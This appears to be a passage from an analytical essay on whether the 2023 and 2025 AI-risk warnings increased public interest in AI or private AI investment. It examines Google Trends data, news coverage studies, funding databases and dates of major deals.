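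Tallinn turned down a seat on Anthropic's board and argued for giving it to Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who had commented on Altman's 2015 blog post. Muehlhauser held the seat until 2024. But Anthropic didn't sign the pause letter published by the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded. An Anthropic co-founder said the company had a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn told Semafor that "Plan A failed".

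Investors' money has since bought little formal power at Anthropic. FTX's shares carried no vote, and neither do those of Amazon and Google, which have together invested about $51 billion. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust can elect most of the board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. This protects the company from pressure by investors who are careless about AI risk, but also by those who worry about it. In December 2026 Tallinn, still an investor, told the BBC that the process of AI helping to build more AI "needs to stop" (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*).

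The claim that investing gave Tallinn influence is also hard to reconcile with the claim that ordinary investors were ready to fund Anthropic. If Anthropic could easily have raised the money elsewhere, it had little reason to give him a say in return. He could still have had some influence because the founders respected him, but then he might have had it without investing.

### What would settle it

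The most useful evidence would be the offers that Anthropic turned down in 2021 and 2022. If other investors had committed to several hundred million dollars, the worried investors barely changed how fast the company grew. If Amodei had asked a dozen venture firms for that much and they had all refused, Bankman-Fried's money would look decisive. The later investments of any firms that Anthropic turned down would show whether Tallinn's investment kept their money out of AI or sent it to a competitor.

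Board minutes would be better evidence than interviews of whether these directors had influence, especially records showing that OpenAI or Anthropic delayed a release or training run after one of them objected. A director who voted with everyone else on every important decision probably changed little, even if the people who paid for the seat were very worried about AI.

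## Search interest and news coverage around the 2023 warnings

Tallinn, Musk and several other investors who feared AI had known about AGI for years, often through friends. Most people who came across a warning in 2023 saw it in the news, and some then searched Google. Article counts and search data can therefore help show whether the warnings made the wider public more interested in AI, but not whether anyone invested as a result.

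### What Google Trends measures

Google Trends charts the popularity of a search term over time. Google says it takes a sample of searches, calculates what share of them contained the term at each point, and scales the results from 0 to 100. The highest point on a chart is always 100, whether it represents a few thousand searches or several million, so the chart does not show the number of searches.

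Suppose, with invented numbers, that "AI risk" appears in 10 of every million searches in a normal week and 50 at its peak. The chart shows 20 and 100. "ChatGPT" peaks at 5,000 per million, which also appears as 100 on its own chart. Someone comparing the two charts might conclude that the public cared as much about the risk as about the chatbot. If they enter both terms in one query, Google scales both to the higher peak. "AI risk" then reaches only 1, and its normal weeks appear as "<1".

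Scores are also shares of all searches, so a term's score can rise because people are searching less for everything else. In their guide to the tool for psychologists, Moon and Barlev (2026) point out that a term can score lower on a day when more people search for it.

Nobody knows why people searched, which is a bigger problem. Google once tried to track influenza from searches for symptoms, and its model failed partly because news of an outbreak led healthy people to search too. A rise in searches for "AGI" after a warning could come from investors, worried parents or students. It could also come from US taxpayers, because AGI also stands for "adjusted gross income", a figure they need for their tax returns. The pause letter became public three weeks before the 2023 filing deadline.

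Google's "topics" are supposed to separate such meanings, but they can fail. On 5 June 2023, British interest in the topic "Boredom" rose to more than ten standard deviations above its average, and Moon and Barlev found that the day's Wordle answer was "ennui".

Google draws a new sample of searches every day, so the same query can give a different result tomorrow. It also adds random noise to protect privacy, and this noise matters most for rare terms. Moon and Barlev found that results were less consistent for rare phrases than for common ones, and for daily data than for weekly data. Both problems affect research on the warnings, because "AI risk" is a fairly rare phrase and separating the effect of the pause letter from that of GPT-4 takes daily data. Moon and Barlev advise particular caution with small effects.

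Some movements in search data are errors. On 6 November 2023 Moon and Barlev noticed that nearly every term they checked had spiked or dipped worldwide on 30 October. The anomalies were gone when they repeated the queries on later days. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, so anyone who downloaded data on AI searches while the error was present could easily have mistaken it for a reaction to the order. *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (2025) adds that updates to Google's algorithms can change a term's level and noise even when what people search for has not meaningfully changed.

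### The jump of summer 2025

Searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" rose sharply on 5 June 2025, stayed high for 58 days, and dropped back on 2 August to their earlier trend of steady growth. None of the main warnings of 2025 came out around the time of the rise. *AI 2027* had come out two months earlier, and Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out three months later.

One suggested cause is a consultation on high-risk AI systems, but the European Commission's AI Office opened it on 6 June, a day after the jump. It lasted six weeks, so it would have closed about two weeks before searches fell. It was also aimed at specialists, who are probably too few to have had such a large effect.

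Nobody seems to have confirmed an explanation for the jump. Its shape suggests an artefact, because interest in a news story usually peaks within days and then fades, whereas this rise began and ended abruptly. Google says it leaves automated searches in the data in rare cases, because removing them would let the senders know it had detected them. A program that sent the same queries for eight weeks could have produced the jump, as could a temporary change in how Google processed the data.

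A researcher can check for such cases by repeating the query on several days, looking at whether unrelated terms also jumped, and seeing whether the rise came from one country. Comparing similar phrases also helps. If searches for "AI risk" rose but searches for "dangers of AI" did not, automated searches are a more likely cause than public worry.

The jump matters for anyone studying the book that came out on 16 September, because the book's apparent effect on search interest depends on the comparison period. Suppose searches for "AI risk" normally score 20, scored 60 during the jump in June and July, and reached 40 in the week of publication. Interest that week would be a third lower than in June and July but double its level in the six weeks from 2 August.

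### The rise in news coverage

In the six months before ChatGPT's release, 18 of the most visited English-language news sites together published an average of 132 articles a month that mentioned AI. In the following six months the average was 842. These figures come from *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024), which is based on 5,846 articles found through Google searches. The rise is given as tenfold in the abstract, but these averages amount to a little over sixfold.

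Even that may be too high. The researchers mention signs that Google's search engine favours recent pages, so it could have missed more older articles than recent ones. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the collection date from before ChatGPT.

The second average also includes the 2023 warnings, because the collection ends on 31 May 2023, the day after the extinction statement. About two of the six months in that average came after the pause letter became public. Six-month averages can't show whether the letter added coverage, because the average would be 842 articles a month whether the sites published 842 every month or 600 a month before the letter and 1,326 a month after it.

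In *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges*, Karanouh (2023) collected headlines about AI and ChatGPT from 100 popular news sources, mostly American. The number of headlines roughly doubled each month, from 748 in December 2022 to 2,716 in February 2023. Daily coverage therefore rose fourfold in two months, before the letter or any of the other main warnings.

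Karanouh attributes the growth partly to a steady run of product launches, including Microsoft's new version of its Bing search engine in February. Her data stop on 29 March, the day the letter became widely known, so they don't measure its effect, but they show that press interest was already growing extremely fast. To show that the letter increased coverage, a researcher would need evidence that coverage grew even faster afterwards, or kept growing when it would otherwise have levelled off.

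Investors had also been reading about reasons to put money into AI for months before the March 2023 letter, and few of those reasons involved extinction. In the roughly 8,000 headlines that remained after Karanouh removed duplicates and irrelevant items, the word "stock" appears 396 times, "market" 343 times and "ethic" 52 times. The headlines were more often positive than negative.

### How much of the coverage was about danger

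The warnings may have affected what journalists wrote about AI more than how much they wrote. Ryazanov and colleagues used software to label the situations described in sentences about AI, such as somebody giving a warning or something being at risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8% after ChatGPT's release. Labels for warnings, which were mostly applied to forms of the verb "to warn", became three times as common relative to other labels.

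Combining these shares with the monthly averages gives a rough idea of where the growth came from:

| Articles per month | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| With danger-related language | 50 | 377 | 327 |
| Without it | 82 | 465 | 383 |
| Total | 132 | 842 | 710 |

More than half of the extra articles contained no danger-related language. Much of the rest had little to do with AGI, because the labels also cover crime, weapons and deception. Two people read 400 of the danger-related sentences and found that AI was the source of the danger in about a third of those from before ChatGPT's release and about two-thirds of those from after it. Much of that change came from specific misuses, such as fraud. Vague or very broad threats, which would probably include fear of superintelligence, roughly doubled to between 28% and 30.5% of the sentences.

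The 2023 warnings can explain only part of this shift. ChatGPT also gave journalists new dangers to write about, such as cheating in exams and more convincing scam emails, which they could have covered without an open letter.

Opinion pages in Sweden show a similar pattern. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched leading newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 opinion pieces that were mainly about AI. Three researchers sorted them by the main kind of risk they discussed. They classed 31 as short-term, which included job losses and biased software, and 11 as long-term, which included hypothetical and existential threats. The other 32 did not argue about risk.

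The number of pieces began to climb in January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release and before the pause letter. Most of the growth was in pieces about short-term risk, with a modest rise in those about long-term risk. One piece about long-term risk was written in response to a release and published on 18 February, more than a month before the letter. It accused leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette and described techniques like ChatGPT as a small step from AGI.

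The sample is small enough for a few people to dominate, and one mathematician wrote four of the eleven pieces on long-term risk. Opinion editors also choose which submissions to publish, so the pieces are a poor guide to news reporting. Still, the letter might have had unusual influence in Sweden, because Max Tegmark, who led the institute behind it, is Swedish and well known there. If the warnings had taken over the debate, long-term risk should have made up more than 15% of the pieces.

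Bruinsma and colleagues write that much media attention turned to long-term risk after the pause letter, and cite articles by Ezra Klein and Yuval Noah Harari in The New York Times as examples. Both articles came out before the letter attracted public attention. According to the paper's footnotes, Klein's appeared on 12 March, before GPT-4 was released, and Harari's on 24 March.

### What the signatories wanted

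Many people who signed the pause letter saw attention as its main purpose. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, emailed 143 early signatories that spring, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

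People signed the letter because they wanted developers, regulators and the public to take notice. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, thought only a letter like this could have attracted so much media coverage and so many questions from regulators. The roboticist Alan Winfield also wanted to draw attention to extraordinary risks, but expected change to come from regulators rather than from signatures.

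The people who replied may not be typical. Three-quarters of those who received the email did not contribute, and those who had lost faith in a pause may have been more eager to explain why they had signed anyway. By the time of the interviews, it was clear that no lab had paused, so some signatories may have reported lower hopes than they had when they signed.

These answers make the awareness mechanism a more serious concern. If attention to AI speeds up investment, the letter could have done harm by drawing the attention many signatories wanted. Investors were not among the three audiences they had in mind, but investors read the same newspapers. Perilli himself doubted that the letter would restrain anyone who saw a once-in-a-lifetime chance to deliver AGI.

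But the companies knew about that chance before the letter. Struckman and Kupiec quote Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, saying that "a race starts today" when the company launched its new Bing in February. Google's management had already declared a "code red" over ChatGPT.

The press covered the letter heavily, though much of the coverage was critical or focused on personalities. Commentators argued about whether a pause was possible and whether the letter dealt with the right dangers. Struckman and Kupiec found that commentators noticed a few famous signatories, such as Musk and Tegmark, and almost none of the hundreds of researchers who signed early. A casual reader could easily have learned that Musk was worried about AI but not why anyone expected AGI soon, which matters much more for the awareness mechanism.

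### A test of whether existential risk crowds out other concerns

The most careful use of search data on the 2023 warnings addresses whether they distracted people from the harms AI already does, rather than whether they increased investment or interest in AGI. Many critics said that year that talk of extinction was having this effect. In late 2023, an AI governance researcher who admitted to being closer to the existential risk side of the dispute noticed that neither side had offered evidence and looked for some.

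The researcher compared policy, search interest, Twitter followers, charitable funding and the history of environmentalism, and found no clear signs of crowding out in any of them. For example, prominent critics of the AI industry gained followers at least as quickly during and after the spring of 2023 as before it.

For the search data, which started in January 2022, the researcher used a simple causal model with three variables:

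- *G* is interest in AI generally.
- *X* is interest in existential risk from AI, which depends partly on *G*.
- *Y* is interest in a current harm, or in a person or organization working on one. It depends on both *G* and *X*.

In its simplest form, the relationship is:

*Y* = α + β*X* + γ*G* + ε

Here α is a constant and ε is everything else that affects *Y*. All three variables are measured in standard deviations, a measure of how much each one normally varies. β is how many standard deviations *Y* changes when interest in existential risk rises by one standard deviation and general interest in AI stays the same. If existential risk crowds out current harms, β should be negative.

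The researcher estimated β for 14 topics, people and organizations. The table shows six of them, along with how much searches changed between the months just after ChatGPT's release and the period after existential risk became prominent:

| Search topic | Estimate of β | 95% interval | Change in searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily M. Bender, a linguist critical of AI companies | 0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 | −0.1 |
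| Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group | 0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 | +0.3 |
| Algorithmic bias | 0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 | +0.5 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 0.1 | −0.16 to 0.30 | −0.5 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |

Ten of the 14 intervals include zero, two are positive, and two are negative. The effects are also fairly small: a change of 0.3 standard deviations would move a topic from an average week to one busier than about 62% of weeks. The researcher names copyright as the only possible case of crowding out, although the interval for AI ethics also lies just below zero.

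As a check, the researcher applied the model to people who warn about existential risk, because interest in the subject should increase searches for them. The results mostly fit this expectation, with estimates of 0.3 for Stuart Russell, 0.2 for Tegmark, and 0.1 each for Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but −0.1 for the less famous Paul Christiano.

The researcher called the results weak evidence and wrote that the causal model was "of course" not accurate, because it probably leaves out other common causes. For example, if a group of authors sues an AI company in a week when few people are reading about extinction, searches for copyright rise while searches for existential risk stay low. Enough such weeks would produce a negative β even if neither subject affected the other. Copyright searches rose by 1.3 standard deviations after the spring, despite the negative estimate.

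Search interest in existential risk and its best-known advocates also fell back after the spring of 2023. If the warnings influenced investors, they probably did so within a few months or through people who kept thinking about AGI after news coverage had faded.

### The same model with AGI as the outcome

To test the awareness mechanism, a researcher could keep the equation and change *Y* to search interest in AGI or AI companies. "OpenAI" is a poor search term because many people type it when they want to use ChatGPT. "How to invest in AI" is closer to the question but probably too rare for good daily data. "Nvidia stock" is more common, though people also search for it after any large change in the price.

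A positive β would then mean that people search more for AGI or AI shares when interest in existential risk is high, even after adjusting for general interest in AI. This seems to match what the awareness mechanism predicts, but the adjustment causes a serious problem.

In the model, general interest in AI raises interest in existential risk, but not the reverse. This is partly right, since a new chatbot leads people to read about AI, and some of them come across the risks. But someone who hears on the radio that AI might kill everyone may then search for "AI" or try ChatGPT for the first time. The broad form of the awareness mechanism consists largely of this second effect, which the model excludes by assumption.

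The size of the error depends on the direction of influence. Suppose *X* and *G* have a correlation of 0.4, and the equation gives β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5.

- **If general interest drives interest in risk**, the effect of *X* on *Y* is just β, or 0.1.
- **If interest in risk drives general interest**, *X* also affects *Y* indirectly. It raises *G* by 0.4, which raises *Y* by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The total effect is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.

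The data are identical in both cases, but the effect of the warnings is three times as large in the second. Leaving *G* out of the equation would give an estimate of 0.3 in both cases, which is too high if chatbots are responsible for the interest in risk. More weeks of data would make the estimates of 0.1 and 0.3 more precise but wouldn't show which one is right.

Timing can partly separate the effect of a warning from that of other AI news. If general searches for AI jumped in the hours after a warning on a day with no other AI news, the warning probably caused the jump. The pause letter and Yudkowsky's essay both appeared on 29 March 2023, which makes their individual effects hard to separate but matters less for estimating the effect of warnings in general. The extinction statement is a cleaner case because it came during a gap in major releases that spring. All three warnings came within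 270 days of ChatGPT's release, the longest period for which Google Trends gives daily data, so a single chart can cover the release and the warnings.

Even the extinction statement's effect on searches is hard to isolate. The statement came out on a Tuesday after a US public holiday, when people were returning to work. Searches for AI tools would probably have risen that day anyway, so the right comparison is with other Tuesdays after long weekends. Many students also finish their courses in late May and stop asking ChatGPT for help, which could hide a real effect over the following weeks.

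A similar test would work for the news. The articles that Ryazanov and colleagues collected have publication dates, so someone could count them by week and separate those that mention the pause letter from the rest. If the number of other articles stayed on trend, the letter added to total coverage, but if it fell by as many articles as the letter added, the letter only changed what the articles were about. The most useful count for the awareness mechanism would be of articles about AI companies and investment that don't mention the warnings.

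### The book and the statement of 2025

The autumn 2025 warnings should be better tests because they were further in time from any event on the scale of the ChatGPT or GPT-4 releases. But no comparable study of searches or news coverage seems to exist for either *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* or the superintelligence statement, and the available search data have several problems.

The book came out on 16 September, six weeks after the unexplained jump in searches for "AI risk" ended, which leaves a short but usable baseline. The baseline for the statement, released on 22 October, may be worse. *Correcting the Signal*, a post by the search-data company TickerTrends, describes a false surge that affected many unrelated search terms at once in mid-October. The post gives no year, but if the surge was in 2025, it came just before the statement and would make any later rise look smaller.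 OpenAI also launched its Atlas web browser on 21 October, so even a rise on the day of the statement could have another cause.

Comparing search interest in 2025 with 2023 is even harder because by 2025 many people could ask a chatbot about AI risk instead of searching, and Google Trends does not record those conversations. It also excludes the searches that Google's own AI features make while preparing an answer. A smaller peak in 2025 could therefore mean that fewer people were interested, or only that fewer used an ordinary Google search.

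Google's Trending Now tool avoids the problem of choosing the right search term by listing the fastest-rising searches in each place. Google extended it to more than 100 countries in August 2024. Archived lists from September and October 2025 would show whether the book, its authors or the statement ever ranked among those searches. If they never did, they probably did not have a large effect on the general public, though they could still have influenced a few readers with money or political power.

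If they did appear, the next step would be to look at what else people searched for. A successful book will almost certainly increase searches for its own title. The awareness mechanism predicts that searches for AI companies, shares and jobs would also rise, and most in the countries where the book was on sale.

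## Private AI funding before and after the 2023 warnings

Public interest in AI can speed up AGI only if it leads someone to fund more AI development. The most cited evidence that funding increased comes from the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Private funding for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content, grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. The pause letter and the extinction statement came out the same year, but the timing alone doesn't show that they caused the increase.

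### What the $25.2 billion includes

The figures come from the data firm Quid. They cover money that private investors, such as venture capital and private equity firms, put into AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. They exclude publicly traded companies, data centres, government money and research that companies fund themselves, according to Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held generative AI companies* (2026). An earlier version of that page, *Global investment in generative AI* (2025), says that Quid does not fully disclose its method.

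Even the growth rate is uncertain. Stanford HAI's summary describes funding as "nearly octupling", while the main text gives nearly nine times, which implies a 2022 figure between $2.8 billion and $3.2 billion. The data company PitchBook uses a broader definition, and its analysis *Generative AI VC Trends* (Burke, 2023) reports $23.2 billion by mid-October 2023, about three and a half times the total for all of 2022.

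Private AI funding fell by 7.2% in 2023, to $96 billion. Excluding generative AI, it fell by roughly 30%, from about $100 billion to $71 billion. Some of that drop may reflect changes in how companies were classified, because Quid identifies generative AI companies by keywords and industry tags. AptEdge, a customer service start-up founded in 2019, began to rely heavily on generative AI only after ChatGPT came out. In *It's been a tough year to raise VC—unless you're an AI startup* (Dowd, 2023), its chief executive called generative AI the "last mile" of the product but said investors wanted to see it. If Quid relabelled companies like this one, generative AI funding would have risen without any increase in total AI investment.

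Later editions continue the series:

| Edition | Newest year covered | Generative AI funding | Reported growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2023 | $25.2 billion | Nearly eight or nine times as much |
| 2025 | 2024 | $33.9 billion | 18.7% |
| 2026 | 2025 | $170.9 billion | Over 200% |

These figures seem to fit the awareness mechanism, but that may be because of revisions to Quid's data. The rows show funding jumping in 2023 and 2025, when prominent warnings came out, and growing slowly in 2024, when none did. However, Quid keeps adding companies to its database, so the rows are not comparable. The growth rate in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) implies that funding in 2023 was $28.6 billion, not $25.2 billion. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives growth of "over 200%" for 2025, which suggests a much larger revision. An increase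 from $33.9 billion to $170.9 billion would be about 400%, so Quid probably now puts 2024 funding at somewhere over $40 billion. In that case, funding also grew fast in 2024, without a major warning.

The biggest deals of 2025 also came slightly too early to be responses to the warnings that followed them. OpenAI announced on 31 March that it was raising $40 billion, three days before *AI 2027* came out, and Anthropic announced $13 billion in funding on 2 September, two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Together the two deals equal almost a third of the year's private AI funding.

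### The deals of 2023

A handful of deals also dominated 2023 funding, so their dates can be checked one by one. The table uses 22 March, the date on the pause letter, and 30 May, the date of the extinction statement.

| Announced in 2023 | Deal | Amount | Agreed before 22 March? | Agreed before 30 May? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 January | Microsoft invests in OpenAI | $10 billion | Yes | Yes |
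| Early February (press reports) | Google buys about 10% of Anthropic | $300 million | Yes | Yes |
| 8 June | Cohere's third major round | $270 million | Unknown | Very probably |
| June | Mistral AI's first round | $112 million | No | Possibly |
| 29 June | Inflection AI's round, from Microsoft, Nvidia, Bill Gates and others | $1.3 billion | Unknown | Probably |
| 24 August | Hugging Face's round | $235 million | Probably not | Probably not |
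| 25 September | Amazon invests in Anthropic | Up to $4 billion | Probably not | Probably not |
| 27 October | Google invests in Anthropic again | Up to $2 billion | Probably not | Probably not |
| 11 December | Mistral AI's second round | $415 million | No | Probably not |

The largest deal, Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI, came two months before the pause letter. It makes up 43% of the $23.2 billion that PitchBook counted by mid-October. Quid probably counted it too, because its 2023 total of $25.2 billion would be hard to reach otherwise. Without the deal, Quid's total would be about $15 billion, still some five times the 2022 figure.

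Amazon's deal with Anthropic and Inflection's round account for another $5.3 billion. Without those two deals and Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, Burke finds only $7.9 billion of generative AI funding by mid-October. At that pace, funding in 2023 would only have matched that of 2021, before ChatGPT and the pause letter. Ordinary venture capitalists knew about the warnings and the chatbots, but as a group they invested no faster than they had two years earlier.

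If the warnings increased any investment, the most likely cases are Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic that autumn. Both were large, came months after the extinction statement, and went to a lab that is trying to build AGI. But both companies also had a commercial reason to invest, because they rent out computing power and Anthropic needed a great deal of it. Burke describes such arrangements as "round-trip deals", in which a cloud company invests in a start-up that promises to spend on its cloud. Corporate investors took part in deals worth 89.7% of generative AI funding in 2023, up from 41.2% the year before. Amazon also had reason to want a partner of its own, since Microsoft already had OpenAI.

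According to Dowd, Mistral raised its first money four weeks after its founding, so both the company and the deal came after the pause letter. But its founders, who came from DeepMind and Meta, planned to publish their models openly, which is nearly the opposite of what people who fear losing control of AI usually want.

### From a decision to a database

The table shows when deals were announced, but the awareness mechanism concerns investors' decisions, which come earlier. An investor meets the founders, offers terms, checks the company's accounts and contracts, signs, and pays. The company may announce the deal at any point after signing. Mistral completed most of this process in four weeks, while a multibillion-dollar deal between large companies can take many months.

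If a deal takes three months to go from decision to announcement, Inflection's, announced on 29 June, would reflect a decision made on 29 March, the day the pause letter became widely known. If it takes one month, any deal announced from the end of April onwards could be a response to the letter. Deals announced in the second quarter of 2023 therefore reflect an unknown mix of decisions made before and after the warnings.

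Databases add a further delay because they keep revising a quarter's figures after it ends. In spring 2023, CB Insights' *State of AI* (2023), a quarterly report on start-up funding, put AI funding for the first three months of the year at $5.4 billion, the lowest since early 2018. By autumn, Science & Enterprise (2023) cited a CB Insights figure of $15.2 billion for the same quarter. A year after the quarter ended, *State of AI* (2024) gave $17.5 billion. The first revision is almost exactly the size of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, which CB Insights had probably left out at first. The number of deals recorded for the quarter also rose, from 554 to 997.

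In early figures, AI funding rose by 74% after the pause letter, from $5.4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $9.4 billion in the second. In the 2024 figures for the same quarters, it fell by 31%.

Databases can also date the same commitment differently. PitchBook placed all of Amazon's $4 billion in the third quarter of 2023, but CB Insights lists $2.8 billion of it on 27 March 2024, when Amazon made the second payment. A researcher looking for a response to the warnings would see that $2.8 billion dated six months later in CB Insights than in PitchBook.

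### AI funding by quarter

The revised CB Insights figures cover every quarter from before ChatGPT's release to a year after the letter. The table separates rounds of $100 million or more from smaller ones, because a few very large deals can make the total a poor guide to what most investors were doing. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Quarter | All AI funding | Rounds of $100 million or more | Smaller rounds | Number of deals |
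|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2022 | 19.8 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 1,162 |
| Q2 2022 | 16.5 | 7.4 | 9.1 | 1,028 |
| Q3 2022 | 10.6 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 896 |
| Q4 2022 (ChatGPT) | 11.7 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 815 |
| Q1 2023 (GPT-4, pause letter) | 17.5 | 12.2 | 5.3 | 997 |
| Q2 2023 (extinction statement) | 12.1 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 960 |
| Q3 2023 | 11.8 | 6.1 | 5.7 | 925 |
| Q4 2023 | 10.6 | 4.7 | 5.9 | 878 |
| Q1 2024 | 13.1 | 8.1 | 5.0 | 739 |

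Total funding fell in each of the three quarters after the pause letter, but this pattern depends on Microsoft's $10 billion deal in the first quarter of 2023. Without that deal, first-quarter funding was $7.5 billion, and funding rose 61% in the second quarter. It is unclear whether the letter caused this increase, because funding only returned to about its level at the end of 2022.

Smaller rounds are a better guide to the typical investor. Funding from these rounds rose by $0.8 billion in the quarter after the letter, fell by half that amount in the next, and never returned to its early 2022 level. The number of deals fell every quarter after the letter. It had jumped in the first quarter of 2023, but more than half of that jump came from incubators and accelerators, which often fund a batch of young companies at once.

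Nine data points are enough to show that no large, lasting rise in total AI funding followed the warnings. They cannot rule out an extra $1 billion a quarter, because total funding from smaller rounds alone often changes by nearly that much for no obvious reason. The earlier power calculation showed that even monthly figures would usually miss quite large effects.

The same table would also make ChatGPT look unimportant, because smaller rounds shrank in the quarter after its release. Yet hardly anyone doubts that ChatGPT attracted investors to AI. The rounds most likely shrank because funding for all kinds of start-ups was collapsing, so a useful test must compare AI companies with other start-ups.

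### The gap between AI and other start-ups

The data company Crunchbase found that total venture funding fell by 38% in 2023, from $462 billion to $285 billion, while AI funding rose by 9%, according to Tech Brew's *AI is still a ray of hope in a dismal startup market* (2024). CB Insights found that AI funding fell by 10% and venture funding as a whole by 42%, according to Crowdfund Insider's *AI Startups Acquired $42.5B Across 2,500 Equity Rounds in Past Year* (2024). The companies disagree about whether AI funding grew, but both found that it did far better than venture funding as a whole. Higher interest rates can explain the general decline, but not why AI avoided most of it.

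If the warnings caused the gap, it should have opened after 29 March 2023 and been widest for labs trying to build AGI. A gap caused by ChatGPT should have opened during the preceding winter and included companies selling ordinary products.

The gap between AI funding and overall venture funding opened during the winter of 2022–23, or even earlier. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2022, AI funding rose by 15% while all venture funding fell by 19%, according to CB Insights figures in *Generative AI Drives Investments, Business Adoption, Public Concerns And New Products* (2023), a column reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. ChatGPT was available for only the last month of the fourth quarter, so it probably can't explain all of the difference. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion had already excited investors that year.

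Dowd compared Series A rounds, usually a company's first large round of venture capital, using data from Carta, which makes software that start-ups use to track their shareholders. From the fourth quarter of 2022 to the first quarter of 2023, AI companies' Series A funding rose by 58%, to $754 million, while other companies' fell by 54%. AI's share of the total rose from 10% to 27%. The pause letter became public three days before the quarter ended, too late to have caused these changes.

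For a while after the letter, either GPT-4 or the warnings could have explained funding trends, since both had just appeared. Total venture funding fell another 18% in the second quarter of 2023, according to Crunchbase figures in SiliconANGLE's *Despite AI hype, venture capital funding declined again in the second quarter* (2023), while the smaller AI rounds tracked by CB Insights grew.

Generative AI funding fell in the months after the warnings, when money from any new group of investors they had attracted should have arrived. It went from $3.7 billion in the second quarter to $3.4 billion in the third and $3.1 billion in the fourth, according to EDGE Insights' *GenAI ecosystem (Q4 2023)*. PitchBook's total for the third quarter was much higher, at $6.1 billion, because of Amazon's commitment to Anthropic, but the number of deals fell by nearly a third, to 101, as Silicon Republic's *Data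 reveals dip in generative AI funding* (2023) reports. The decline might still have been larger without the warnings.

The kinds of companies investors chose also suggest that they were responding to products. By mid-October, funding for coding assistants had risen more than fivefold on the year before, to $369 million. Burke links this growth to GPT-4's record results on programming tasks. Funding for applications in law, finance, education and industry was on pace to more than double, while deals for music generation, speech recognition and video fell sharply. Investors seem to have favored uses that chatbots had just become good at, and the threat of extinction is a poor explanation for that choice.

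The concentration of money in OpenAI and Anthropic is consistent with the awareness mechanism. But it could also have happened because large companies wanted the best available models, and it began with Microsoft's investment in January, before either warning.

### The reasons investors gave

Investors and lawyers who spoke to Dowd in summer 2023 talked about ChatGPT, the size of the market and the risk of backing the wrong company. One lawyer for technology companies described the "wonder effect" of the new tools. Nobody in Dowd's article mentioned the pause letter, the extinction statement or AGI. S&P Global (2024) also connected the surge in generative AI funding to ChatGPT's release.

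According to Stanford HAI, AI came up in 394 earnings calls by Fortune 500 companies in 2023, up from 266 in 2022, and the most common theme was generative AI. Executives use these calls to explain their results to investors, so the calls are a natural place to justify new spending.

The quarterly pattern fits the ChatGPT explanation less well. CFO Dive cites a count of 7,358 AI-related terms on S&P 500 companies' calls in the second quarter of 2023, about 4.6 times as many as in the previous quarter and 3.3 times as many as in the last quarter of 2022. Mentions therefore fell just after ChatGPT's release and rose sharply just after the pause letter. However, GPT-4 came out within two weeks of the letter, and two days after its release Microsoft announced that it would build the model into Word and Excel. Executives had new products to discuss, and the count does not include what they said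 about them.

*Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023) describes a podcast interview in which Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, called the letter a conversation starter and said a pause would not work without governments. When the interviewers asked why he couldn't email his engineers and tell them to stop, he asked what that would achieve if others carried on. His answer shows that competition was keeping Google from pausing, but that competition existed before the letter. He gave no sign that the letter had made him want to invest more.

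None of these investors or executives cited a warning as a reason to invest in AI. Later documents are similar. When Anthropic announced its $65 billion round in 2026, for example, it pointed to customers and revenue. But a few interviews are a small sample, and people who invest other people's money have good reason to talk about markets rather than human extinction. A venture capitalist who became convinced by the extinction statement that AGI was near could describe AGI to clients as a large opportunity without mentioning the statement.

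A researcher could test this fairly easily by searching transcripts of earnings calls for "extinction", "existential", "open letter" and "superintelligence", and reading the passages in which executives discuss their spending. If executives raise the warnings mainly when analysts ask about regulation, the transcripts would not support the awareness mechanism. If they mention the warnings while explaining why the company must spend more, that would be the best evidence for the mechanism so far.

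### The argument of Swoboda and colleagues

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) is the most direct published reply to the claim that talk of AI risk attracts money. The seven researchers who wrote it, most of them philosophers, reconstruct the argument of the 2023 *Nature* editorial and similar articles. They then examine, in three steps, one of the argument's premises, that discussing existential risk increases hype and investment.

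They accept that investment rose almost eightfold alongside the discussion, but on whether the discussion caused the rise, they write that "there is no evidence that it has". They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. It increased interest and investment in generative AI, and faster development then made more people worry about existential risk. They also argue that even if the discussion had raised investment, this would not necessarily distract from the harms AI does today, because some of the money could go towards reducing them.

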